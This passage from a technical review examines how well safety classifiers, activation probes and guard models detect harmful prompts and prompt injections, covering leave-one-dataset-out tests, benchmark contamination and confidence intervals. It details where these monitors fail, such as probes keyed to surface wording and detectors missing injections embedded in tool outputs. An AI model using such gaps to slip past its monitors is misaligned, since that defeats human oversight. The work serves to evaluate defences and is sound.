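| Remedy | Change in overall LODO result (points) |
|---|---|
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train the classifier so that a second network can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance the two classes | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Weight examples by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
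| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Weight examples by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The last and most direct remedy, removing the directions in the activations that identify the dataset, failed. It raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of injected emails, by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks.

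Fomin tuned these remedies only lightly, and a more thorough search might find a better version. The second remedy in particular gave unstable results from seed to seed.

### More datasets and more probe designs

David and colleagues repeated the LODO test on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and five probe designs. The AUROC and recall columns cover only the seven datasets that contain both classes, while the accuracy column covers all 29.

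| Probe | Pooled AUROC | Mean AUROC per dataset | Accuracy | Mean recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.796 | 0.814 | 77.5% | 38.9% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.845 | 0.863 | 80.0% | 44.3% |
| MLP | 0.747 | 0.844 | 79.8% | 40.6% |
| Attention | 0.810 | 0.918 | 81.0% | 46.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.839 | 0.879 | 82.1% | 44.3% |

David and colleagues compare the best mean, 0.918, with the cross-validated AUROC of 0.998. These figures come from different probes. The linear probe scored 0.998 in cross-validation, but its mean was 0.814. Cross-validation also compares prompts from all 29 datasets, including easy pairs such as a jailbreak and a Python exercise, whereas the mean compares prompts only within a dataset. Some of the drop probably comes from this difference.

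Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell much further. The linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in cross-validation. Under LODO, it caught 93.5% on SafeGuard but only 2.4% on BIPIA and 0.5% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The AgentDojo figure is unreliable because only about 1% of its 5,000 prompts are harmless, so one or two harmless prompts with high scores can determine the threshold. BIPIA has about 700 harmless prompts, so its figure is more reliable.

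At a threshold of 0.5, all five probes also flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT, a harmless set of conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. On xLAM, another harmless dataset about tool use, the linear probe flagged 92.7% of prompts, while the attention probe flagged 0.5%. Much of the tool use in the training data came from attacks, so some probes may have learned to associate tool use itself with attacks.

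### Superficial patterns

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied which patterns such probes learn by training each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using seven language models. Accuracy on new examples from the same two datasets was at least 98.8%. On two unfamiliar harmful datasets, the probes caught between 0% and 43.4% of the prompts. This is a harsher test than LODO, because a probe trained on only one harmful dataset has little chance to learn what harmful prompts have in common.

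A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually over 95%, on test examples from the same datasets as its training data. A high score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a probe has learned anything beyond vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On three of the language models, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so the phrasing must have triggered many of the false alarms. Some of the replacements are odd English, which may have also triggered false alarms, but the probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of natural questions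 such as "How to kill a Python process".

Guard models can do much worse on newly written prompts too, as Young found, although they may have memorised items from public benchmarks.

### Objections to LODO

LODO may understate accuracy if the classifier will run on traffic like its training data. A company that trains on its own logs and serves the same customers has good reason to trust a test on later logs. If a share u of traffic comes from new sources, the overall false positive rate is

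FPR = (1 − u) · FPR on familiar sources + u · FPR on new sources

With the two Enron figures and u = 10%, this gives 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 17.4% = 2.5%, which is far below the LODO figure but still three times the ordinary test figure. LODO also tests classifiers trained on less data than the final one. Leaving out BIPIA, for example, removes more than half of the prompts in the three datasets of indirect prompt injections.

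LODO can also overestimate accuracy, because a left-out dataset may closely resemble one that remains. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. And LODO does not measure how well a classifier performs against attackers who adapt to it.

The pooled AUROC is flawed because it combines scores from a different classifier for each left-out dataset, and these classifiers may use different scales. Suppose one classifier gives a harmful prompt 0.9 and a harmless one 0.6, and another gives a harmful prompt 0.5 and a harmless one 0.2. Both rank their own pair correctly, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because the second harmful prompt scores below the first harmless one. This probably explains why the MLP probe has the lowest pooled AUROC in the table but a higher mean than the linear probe.

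Datasets with a single class can cause another bias. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, explain that leaving out a harmful example lowers the harmful share of the training data, which tends to lower that example's score. On random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Leaving out a whole dataset can shift the balance considerably. Without Mosscap, the malicious share of Fomin's training data falls from 47% to 41%. But Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this bias. Austin and colleagues also found that this bias matters little when the signal is strong.

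*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that computing AUROC separately for each dataset avoids both problems, but this is impossible for datasets with only one class. On Fomin's six mixed datasets, the separate AUROCs range from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. Mismatched scales can't explain the BIPIA result, since a single classifier produced all the BIPIA scores.

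A left-out dataset may also define harm differently. A Mosscap prompt that asks for a password is malicious only because the system's instructions say to keep the password secret. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers present some probes as deception detectors but effectively train them to detect lies. Such a probe could fail on a dataset of misleading but true statements without being a bad lie detector. Relabelling a sample of the left-out dataset under the developer's own definition would show how many of the errors in that sample come from the difference in definitions.

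Different definitions probably don't explain the failures that Wang and colleagues found. When they asked three language models whether the HarmBench prompts were safe, the models recognised at least 96.5% as harmful, but probes on the same models caught at most 30.5%.

### Tuning without using the left-out dataset

A developer who tries many configurations and reports the one with the best LODO score brings selection bias back, because the left-out datasets have become validation data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that, in image classification, choosing settings on the left-out type of image raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. The increase fell to between 0.04 and 0.72 points when one choice had to serve three types of image. These increases are small compared with Fomin's gaps but could change the order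 of probes with similar scores. In Fomin's LODO tests on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, logistic regression beat a small neural network by 1.7 points.

The remedy is the nested cross-validation described earlier, with whole datasets as the folds. With Fomin's 17 datasets, the developer sets one aside, runs LODO on the other 16 to pick the best configuration, retrains that configuration on all 16, and tests it on the one set aside. The developer repeats this with each dataset as the outer test set.

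Researchers have to choose everything in the inner loop, including the layer and the threshold. The best threshold for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the mixed datasets. David et al. and Hollinsworth et al. both set the thresholds for their recall figures on the test data.

With 20 configurations, the procedure takes 17 × (16 × 20 + 1) = 5,457 training runs. Half of the inner runs are duplicates, since a classifier trained without datasets A and B can be used both when A is the outer test set and when B is. Reusing these runs cuts the total to 2,737. Using a few groups of datasets as the outer test sets requires fewer runs. *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* describes a medical example with three groups of studies. Scores from ordinary cross-validation in the inner loop fell substantially on the outer studies, while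 scores from leaving out one study at a time fell much less.

An inner LODO loop doesn't always choose the best settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three ways of choosing settings for a standard image classifier on seven collections of images. Average accuracy on the left-out images was 63.8% when settings were chosen with an inner LODO loop, 67.0% with ordinary validation data, and 68.9% with images of the left-out type. Most of the difference between the first two comes from one artificial collection of coloured digits. Without it, the averages are 68.7%, 69.5% and 70.7%. A developer can therefore choose settings with ordinary validation data instead of an inner LODO loop, which also reduces the number of training runs considerably.

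## Repeated use of public safety benchmarks

Testing on a left-out dataset works only if that dataset is new to the classifier, and public benchmarks become less new over time. One reason is contamination, where benchmark items or close copies of them end up in the training data of later classifiers. The other is adaptive reuse, where many teams score their classifiers on the same few benchmarks and keep whatever does well, so the field gradually selects methods that suit those items. This selection bias can happen even if no classifier trains on a test item.

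### How scores reveal a test set

Reusing a test set does little harm if developers fix all their classifiers before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. With k classifiers and n test items, the probability that any measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

For 1,700 items, the 95% margin is 3.3 percentage points for one classifier and only 5.6 points for a thousand.

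The bound fails once developers use earlier scores to design the next classifier. Suppose a developer submits k lists of random verdicts on n = 1,000 prompts without reading the prompts. The developer reverses every verdict in the lists that score below 50%, then submits the majority vote of all the lists. Each list is now right slightly more than half the time on these prompts, and the vote combines those small advantages. Its expected score is about Φ(0.8 · √(k/n)), although its true accuracy is still 50%.

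| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

Blum and Hardt point out that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can grow this way, with the square root of k. Honest developers don't submit random verdicts, but they do something similar on a smaller scale when they keep changes that raise the benchmark score and drop those that lower it.

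### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods from 2015 limit how much the scores reveal. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the held-out data:

1. The developer analyses the training data freely and asks Thresholdout to check a result, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout computes the result on both the training data and the held-out data.
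3. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out value with some random noise added.

The Ladder, a simpler method for competitions, reports a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by more than a fixed step η, and rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of one point and a previous best error of 12%, it reports 12% for a submission with an error of 11.6%, and 11% for one with an error of 10.7%. The reported error can fall only about 1/η times, so contestants learn little about the labels however many entries they submit.

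Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n, but this guarantee is too weak to be useful for a typical safety benchmark. With 1,700 items and 1,000 submissions, their formula gives a margin of about 30 points at the best choice of η. With 100,000 items, the margin would still be about 7 or 8 points. In practice, the Ladder did much better than this worst case. When Blum and Hardt deliberately tried to inflate scores, it showed only a small bias, while the leaderboard used by the competition site Kaggle quickly lost accuracy.

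A contestant can also get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that enters many variants of a model and publicises only the best one gains a similar advantage. Both safeguards also require hidden test data or labels, but anyone can download the labels of most public safety benchmarks and score a classifier as often as they like.

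### Why adaptive reuse is often mild

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how much damage a decade of reuse had done to two image benchmarks. They built new test sets by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could, then scored old and recent models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Such a drop has three possible parts:

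drop = overfitting to the old test set + difference between the old and new images + sampling error

Sampling error was at most about one point on ImageNet. Recent models, which developers had tuned longest against the old test set, lost the least accuracy on the new one. They would have lost the most if overfitting were the main cause of the drop. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test to about 1.1, while the ranking of the models hardly changed.

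That leaves the images themselves. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of correctly labelled images. The versions differed only in how often human annotators had picked each image as an example of its class.

| Average share of annotators who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
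| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor choice in building a test set can therefore change accuracy by 14 points without any overfitting. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that overfitting lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, but it didn't produce the models' ranking. Blum and Hardt also examined one Kaggle competition and found little overfitting.

Safety benchmarks are probably more vulnerable to repeated use than larger ones, because many have only a few hundred items. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, report one of the few direct checks. They used three test sets while developing a small Russian and English guard model and set aside a fourth, which they scored once at the end. On the fourth set, the guard wrongly flagged 56% of harmless responses, compared with 4% and 19% on two of the development sets. But it missed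 9% of harmful requests, compared with 11% and 21%. The harmless responses in the fourth set were unusual in that they all came from conversations where a user had tried to manipulate the model, so Oblakov and colleagues don't treat the difference as a measure of selection bias.

They also compared their guard with 34 others on 19 groups of benchmarks. It ranked third overall, but fifth without the three groups they had built and used in development.

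### How much contamination can add

If a classifier has seen a share f of the test items in training, its score is too high by

f · (accuracy on seen items − accuracy on unseen items)

An audit by Oblakov and colleagues found that 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis 2.0 test set overlap with the training data of HiveTraceGuard-Pro. With that much overlap, a guard that classifies every seen prompt correctly and 80% of unseen ones would score 4.3 points above its accuracy on unseen prompts. The audit rescored HiveTraceGuard-Pro after removing overlapping items from this and other test sets.

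| Test set | Share that overlaps | Score on all items | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 0.823 | 0.823 without exact copies, 0.809 without near copies |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall 0.806 | 0.784 |
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | Recall 0.999 | Changed by less than 0.001 |

Removing copies from the test set has a small effect, and it doesn't undo what the guard learned from similar items. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a study of 15 prompt-injection detectors, separates the effect of copies from that of similar items. The training data of one detector, PIGuard, includes 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which contain many of the attacks in BIPIA's training half but none from its test half. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 97.9% of injections when Liu used both halves and 95.1% with the test half alone, so direct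 overlap added less than three percentage points. On AgentDojo, which PIGuard had not trained on, it caught 2.1%.

Liu also found a natural experiment in another collection, InjecAgent. PIGuard had trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into the output of software tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction it had seen and 55.8% of those with one it hadn't, so having seen the wording didn't help it in a new kind of text. PIGuard's high BIPIA score therefore seems to come mostly from training on the same kind of input (the problem of shared sources discussed earlier) rather than from memorising test items.

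Overlap audits can easily miss copies. The English version of the Russian injection set is a translation of the same items, but the audit by Oblakov and colleagues found only 0.07% overlap because it compared texts within one language. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) reports that AdvBench shares few exact 13-word sequences with its other data, but that about 15% of its items are near paraphrases. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) deletes any test sample that nearly duplicates a training sample.

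Guard developers can't easily audit the base model because its training data usually isn't public. *Gate AI* (2026) states that BIPIA and similar datasets are almost certainly in the training data of every modern base model, but doesn't measure the effect.

### Young's public and new prompts

Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, the largest drop reported for a guard model. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points. Young suggests that training on benchmark data may explain the drops, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

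Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. The public set has about 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, whereas the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless ones. A guard that never flagged anything would be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 32 points without any contamination.

Recall on harmful prompts is a fairer comparison. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but the published totals narrow it down to the ranges below. We can't calculate exact values because the number of new harmless prompts each guard got right is unknown.

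| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

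LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but the mix of prompts can account for the whole drop, so its recall may not have fallen.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small gap isn't a sign of quality either, since random guessing would produce no gap. The guard caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and got only 66% of the harmless ones right. Young also reports that it let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts, so it apparently gave no readable verdict on more than a third of them.

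The drop for the three best guards is real, and for Qwen3Guard-8B it is very large. By the formula above, memorisation alone could explain Qwen3Guard's drop only if the model had memorised at least 84% of the harmful public prompts. That is possible, since the public collections are old and widely used, but 84% is far more than the overlaps Oblakov and colleagues found for their own guard.

Difficulty is at least as plausible a cause, since the new prompts were less explicit than the public ones and Young concedes a possible bias towards attack styles expected to succeed. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is also about 8 points. But Qwen3Guard ranked first on the public prompts and behind both WildGuard-7B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B on the new ones. If the new prompts had been harder for every guard to the same degree, the ranking should not have changed, so Qwen3Guard may have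 had an advantage on the public prompts that the other two lacked.

### A detector that went from 1.000 to 0.000

In an even more extreme case, Neves and colleagues found that the detector ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on their own 50 synthetic prompts but 0.000 in their threshold comparison on the JBB-Behaviors benchmark. They interpret this contrast as evidence of memorisation.

A task mismatch explains the zero better. ProtectAI v2 detects prompt injections, whereas JBB-Behaviors mostly tests whether a classifier recognises plain requests for harmful content. These requests contain no injected instructions, so an injection detector should ignore them. ProtectAI v2 flagged almost nothing in the benchmark, which fits this explanation. The perfect score is also weak evidence of memorisation, because a language model generated the 50 prompts for a private test set. Neves and colleagues acknowledge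 that these prompts may resemble published attacks, but the detector can't have trained on the set itself.

The study also tested deepset's injection detector, which reached an F1 of 0.701 on JBB-Behaviors but flagged half of the harmless prompts and 81% of the harmful ones. Liu excluded the same detector because it flagged every harmless software document in an initial check.

However, ProtectAI v2 generalises badly even at detecting prompt injections, the task it was trained for. At a false positive rate of 1%, Liu found that it caught 0.7% of the injections in BIPIA, 0.5% in AgentDojo and 10.1% in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. These injections are embedded in documents and tool outputs, which may differ from the prompts it was trained on.

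### Guard models on threats from 2026

Prompts that first appeared after a guard's release can't have been in its training data. For *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected test prompts from the live traffic of a commercial guardrail between April and June 2026. The prompts cover three new jailbreak techniques and three categories of harm that the guardrail had not been trained on, such as help with gambling. The table averages the published F1 scores for five of the eight open guards the researchers tested.

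| Guard model | Six public benchmarks | Three new techniques | Three new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.4 | 84.6 | 61.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 86.9 | 69.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.6 | 85.8 | 46.6 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 73.2 | 60.0 | 32.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.2 | 39.8 | 24.2 |

Qwen3Guard-8B did as well on the new techniques as on the public benchmarks, and its F1 fell only on the new categories. If its public scores came mainly from memorised prompts, it should have done worse on both. The drop may instead have occurred because its developers defined harm differently in those categories or never considered them. No open guard scored above 28 on one new category, misinformation about territorial sovereignty.

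These results probably understate how well the guards handle new traffic, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that a deployed guardrail had missed. F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts, which may differ between the sets. Still, the eight open guards rank in nearly the same order by average F1 on the six new threats as on the public benchmarks. Only YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B moves by more than one place, from second to fourth. This resembles the ImageNet result, where scores also fell but the ranking stayed similar.

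Liu's injection detectors behaved quite differently. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so knowing which of two detectors did better on one benchmark was almost no help in predicting which did better on the other. It was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, although the rankings by false positive rate on those two agreed much better, at 0.67. Public rankings may therefore be a decent guide for general guard models but a poor one for specialised injection detectors, which often train on a narrower range of inputs.

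Testing many guards on the same data doesn't by itself prevent contamination. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on about 2,000 prompts and reported an F1 of 88.4 for Qwen3Guard-8B. The prompts come from two public datasets, S-Eval and WildChat, so we can't tell from the score whether Qwen3Guard benefited from seeing some of them in training.

### Telling contamination from difficulty

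Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations, and they work best together.

The developer first needs a set of new items that matches the old one in difficulty. The two sets should have the same share of harmful prompts, the same definition of harm and a similar mix of explicit and subtle requests. Human annotators could rate both sets without knowing which is which. Even then, the ImageNet results suggest that small differences in selection can move scores by several points, so the developer also needs a comparison guard that has never trained on the old items. If contamination explains a drop in accuracy on the new items, the suspect guard should lose more accuracy than the comparison guard.

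In Young's data, recall fell by about 58 points for Qwen3Guard-8B and about 36 for Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B between the public prompts and the new ones. The 22-point difference would be a rough estimate of contamination if Granite had never seen the public prompts and the new ones were equally hard for both guards, but there is no evidence for either assumption.

An overlap audit provides the second kind of evidence if it searches for paraphrases and translations as well as exact copies. The developer can compare accuracy on seen and unseen items within the same benchmark, as Liu did with the InjecAgent instructions. Unlike a comparison between benchmarks, this holds the format constant. Retraining the guard without the overlapping items would be a more direct test, but it would take far more compute.

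The third method is to sort test items by when they first appeared and plot accuracy against time. A sudden drop at the end of the guard's training period would suggest contamination, while a gradual decline would suggest that the threats are changing. This method works even when the training data is secret, but the evaluator has to keep collecting new items or leave some unpublished, because each published set can enter the next guard's training data.

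## Measuring the uncertainty of a reported accuracy

Accuracy on a test set is only an estimate, even if no developer has trained on or tuned against that set, because another sample of prompts or another training run would have produced a different score. A confidence interval estimates how much the score would vary, but it reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. Young's intervals for ten guard models account for the choice of test prompts but not for retraining. Islam and colleagues report standard deviations across training runs of ARBITER, which leave out variation from the choice of prompts.

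### Adding up the sources of variance

Suppose a researcher tests a training method on d datasets with n test items in total, using m random splits of the training data and k seeds. If the sources vary independently, the variance of the mean score is roughly

σ²(datasets)/d + σ²(items)/n + σ²(splits)/m + σ²(seeds)/k + σ²(rest)/(nk)

The items term accounts for some prompts being harder than others for every training run. The last term accounts for chance variation in how a particular run does on a particular prompt. The standard error is the square root of the whole sum.

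Suppose a hypothetical guard model has an average accuracy of 90% and a fixed training set. The variance per item is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, of which 0.07 comes from differences in difficulty between items and 0.02 from randomness in individual runs. The model's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between seeds and 5 percentage points between datasets. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

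| Test | Standard error for these datasets | Standard error for new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 1,000 items, 3 seeds | 0.92 | 5.08 |
| 30 seeds instead of 3 | 0.85 | 5.07 |
| 10,000 items instead of 1,000 | 0.40 | 5.02 |
| 10 datasets of 100 items each | 0.92 | 1.83 |

Using ten times as many seeds barely helps here, while using ten times as many items more than halves the first standard error. Only adding datasets reduces the second much. A standard deviation of 5 points between datasets is modest compared with the variation in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out results, where accuracy ranged from 43% to nearly 100%.

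### Relative sizes in machine learning generally

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of variance on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. They trained each model 200 times per source, varying only that source. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Repeating the whole hyperparameter search caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights.

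Resampling changed both the training and the test data, but the binomial formula √(p(1 − p)/n) predicted the resulting spread well, so most of that spread seems to come from the limited number of test items. None of the tasks involved safety classifiers. Bouthillier and colleagues also warn that variances measured one source at a time don't simply add up to the total, because the sources interact.

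They also explain why extra seeds soon stop helping. If all k runs share the same data split and hyperparameters, they share the luck of those choices. With a variance of v per run and an average correlation of ρ between runs, the variance of their mean is

(v/k) · [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

As k grows, this approaches ρv instead of zero. On the most favourable task, 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights were equivalent to about two fully independent repetitions of the experiment. When everything except the hyperparameter search varied, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the search every time.

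### Intervals from a few seeds

When ARBITER was trained on ToxicChat and tested on Aegis 2.0, its F1 had a standard deviation of 1.08 points across three seeds. The 95% interval for the average over all possible seeds has a half-width of

t · s/√k = 4.30 × 1.08/√3 = 2.7 points

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is much larger than the usual 1.96 because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Using 1.96 would give a half-width of 1.2 points, which is far too narrow.

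| Seeds | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width if s = 1.08 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the width of the confidence interval, so the first few extra runs are the most valuable. Even with more seeds, the interval reflects only the variation from retraining on the same data and testing on the same prompts.

### Clustered test items

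The formulas above treat test items as independent. But many safety test sets contain several versions of the same prompt, and a classifier that misses one version will often miss the others. Kramár and colleagues made their jailbreak test set by applying known jailbreaks to the short attack prompts in their test data. They list 918 attack prompts and 17,108 jailbreak prompts, or about 19 versions of each attack.

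If clusters contain m items on average, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two items in the same cluster, then

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The denominator, called the design effect, is the same factor as in the formula for correlated runs. The table applies it to the jailbreak set and gives the 95% margin around Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate of 8.74%.

| Correlation within a cluster | Effective sample size | Margin (points) |
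|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,108 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 6,190 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1,740 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 918 | 1.8 |

Kramár and colleagues don't report the correlation, but results on other benchmarks suggest that it could be 0.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with ones that account for clusters. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. It was 1.88 times as large on mathematics problems translated into ten languages, which implies about 0.3.

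The jailbreak prompts also cluster by technique, since each technique appears with hundreds of attack prompts. If there are 19 techniques and the correlation within a technique is only 0.05, the effective sample size for predicting performance on new techniques is about 370. Adding more attack prompts would hardly raise it.

The practical remedy is to resample whole clusters when computing an interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that each have several paraphrases. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the items inside each chosen cluster, gives more conservative intervals.

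### Comparing two classifiers on the same items

When two classifiers are tested on the same prompts, an unusually easy or hard set tends to raise or lower both scores together, so the difference between the scores is often more certain than either score. Suppose classifier A gets 900 of 1,000 prompts right and classifier B gets 880.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 850 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

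The 920 prompts on which both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 80. With b prompts that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, it computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0

This gives a p-value of 0.025, meaning two equally accurate classifiers would show a gap at least this large 2.5% of the time. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would give 0.15.

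Qwen3Guard-8B scored 85.3% (interval 83.4% to 87.1%) and WildGuard-7B scored 82.8% (interval 80.8% to 84.8%). The intervals overlap, but Young compared the guards with McNemar's paired test and got p < 0.001. For a gap of about 36 prompts to be this significant, there can be at most about 120 prompts that exactly one guard classified correctly. The test applies to prompts like those in the whole set, and WildGuard scored higher on Young's newly written prompts.

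McNemar's test also treats both classifiers as fixed, so it can't show that one training method is better than another. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026), a study of language models for Tagalog, points out that a difference can be significant across test items and still disappear after retraining. It therefore accepts a difference only if it is significant across items and larger than the spread between seeds. With three seeds per condition, the second requirement is a rule of thumb rather than a formal test.

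Bouthillier and colleagues suggest pairing the training runs too. In each pair, methods A and B train on the same data split with the same seed, and the researcher counts how often A wins. They call A better if the 95% interval for this share lies entirely above 50% and extends past 75%. Reliably detecting a true share of 75% takes 29 pairs of runs. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of the improvements it was designed to detect, whereas comparing one run of each method missed about 75%.

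### A bootstrap over seeds and items

F1 and AUROC aren't averages of item scores, so the simple variance formulas don't apply to them. A bootstrap works for any metric and can cover seeds and items together. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a version for comparing language models trained with several seeds. For two safety classifiers, the procedure is:

1. Draw k seeds at random with replacement from the k available for each method. If the runs are paired, draw the pairs.
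2. Draw test items with replacement, or whole clusters if the items are related, and use the same draw for both methods.
3. Compute the metric for every drawn seed on the drawn items, average over seeds, and take the difference between the methods.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Resampling only the items is more common and takes no extra training, but *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that it leaves out the variation from fitting the models.

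The bootstrap is unreliable with very few seeds. If three runs score 83.92, 85.00 and 86.08, their standard deviation is 1.08. When only the seeds are resampled, one resample in 27 contains the lowest score three times, and one in 27 contains the highest three times. Each of these has a probability of about 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% in each tail of a 95% interval, so the interval runs exactly from the lowest score to the highest. Its width is ±1.08 points, compared with ±2.7 from the t distribution.

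*ScandEval* (2023), a benchmark for Scandinavian languages, uses a simpler method. It fine-tunes each model ten times, each time with a new seed and a resampled test set, so the spread of the ten scores reflects both seed variance and the choice of test items. However, dividing their standard deviation by √10 would understate the uncertainty from the choice of test items, because all ten test sets are drawn from the same original items.

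### The best-of-100-seeds bootstrap

Kramár and colleagues wanted to know which probe design would win if they repeated their best-of-100 seed selection. They resampled the 100 seeds of each design, picked each design's best seed on validation data, and compared the test losses of the selected seeds. The table shows how often each of their top designs beat each baseline.

| Top design | Linear probes | Attention probe | MultiMax probe |
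|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 100% | over 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Selected probe's variant with MultiMax scoring | over 99.9% | over 91% | over 99% |
| AlphaEvolve | 100% | over 96% | over 99% |

The top designs clearly beat the linear baselines, but the bootstrap can't separate the top designs from each other. The selected probe and AlphaEvolve were almost exactly tied, and the selected probe beat its own MultiMax variant in 48% of comparisons. Kramár and colleagues describe all three top designs as significantly better than every baseline, although one of them beat the attention probe in 91% of comparisons, short of the usual 95%.

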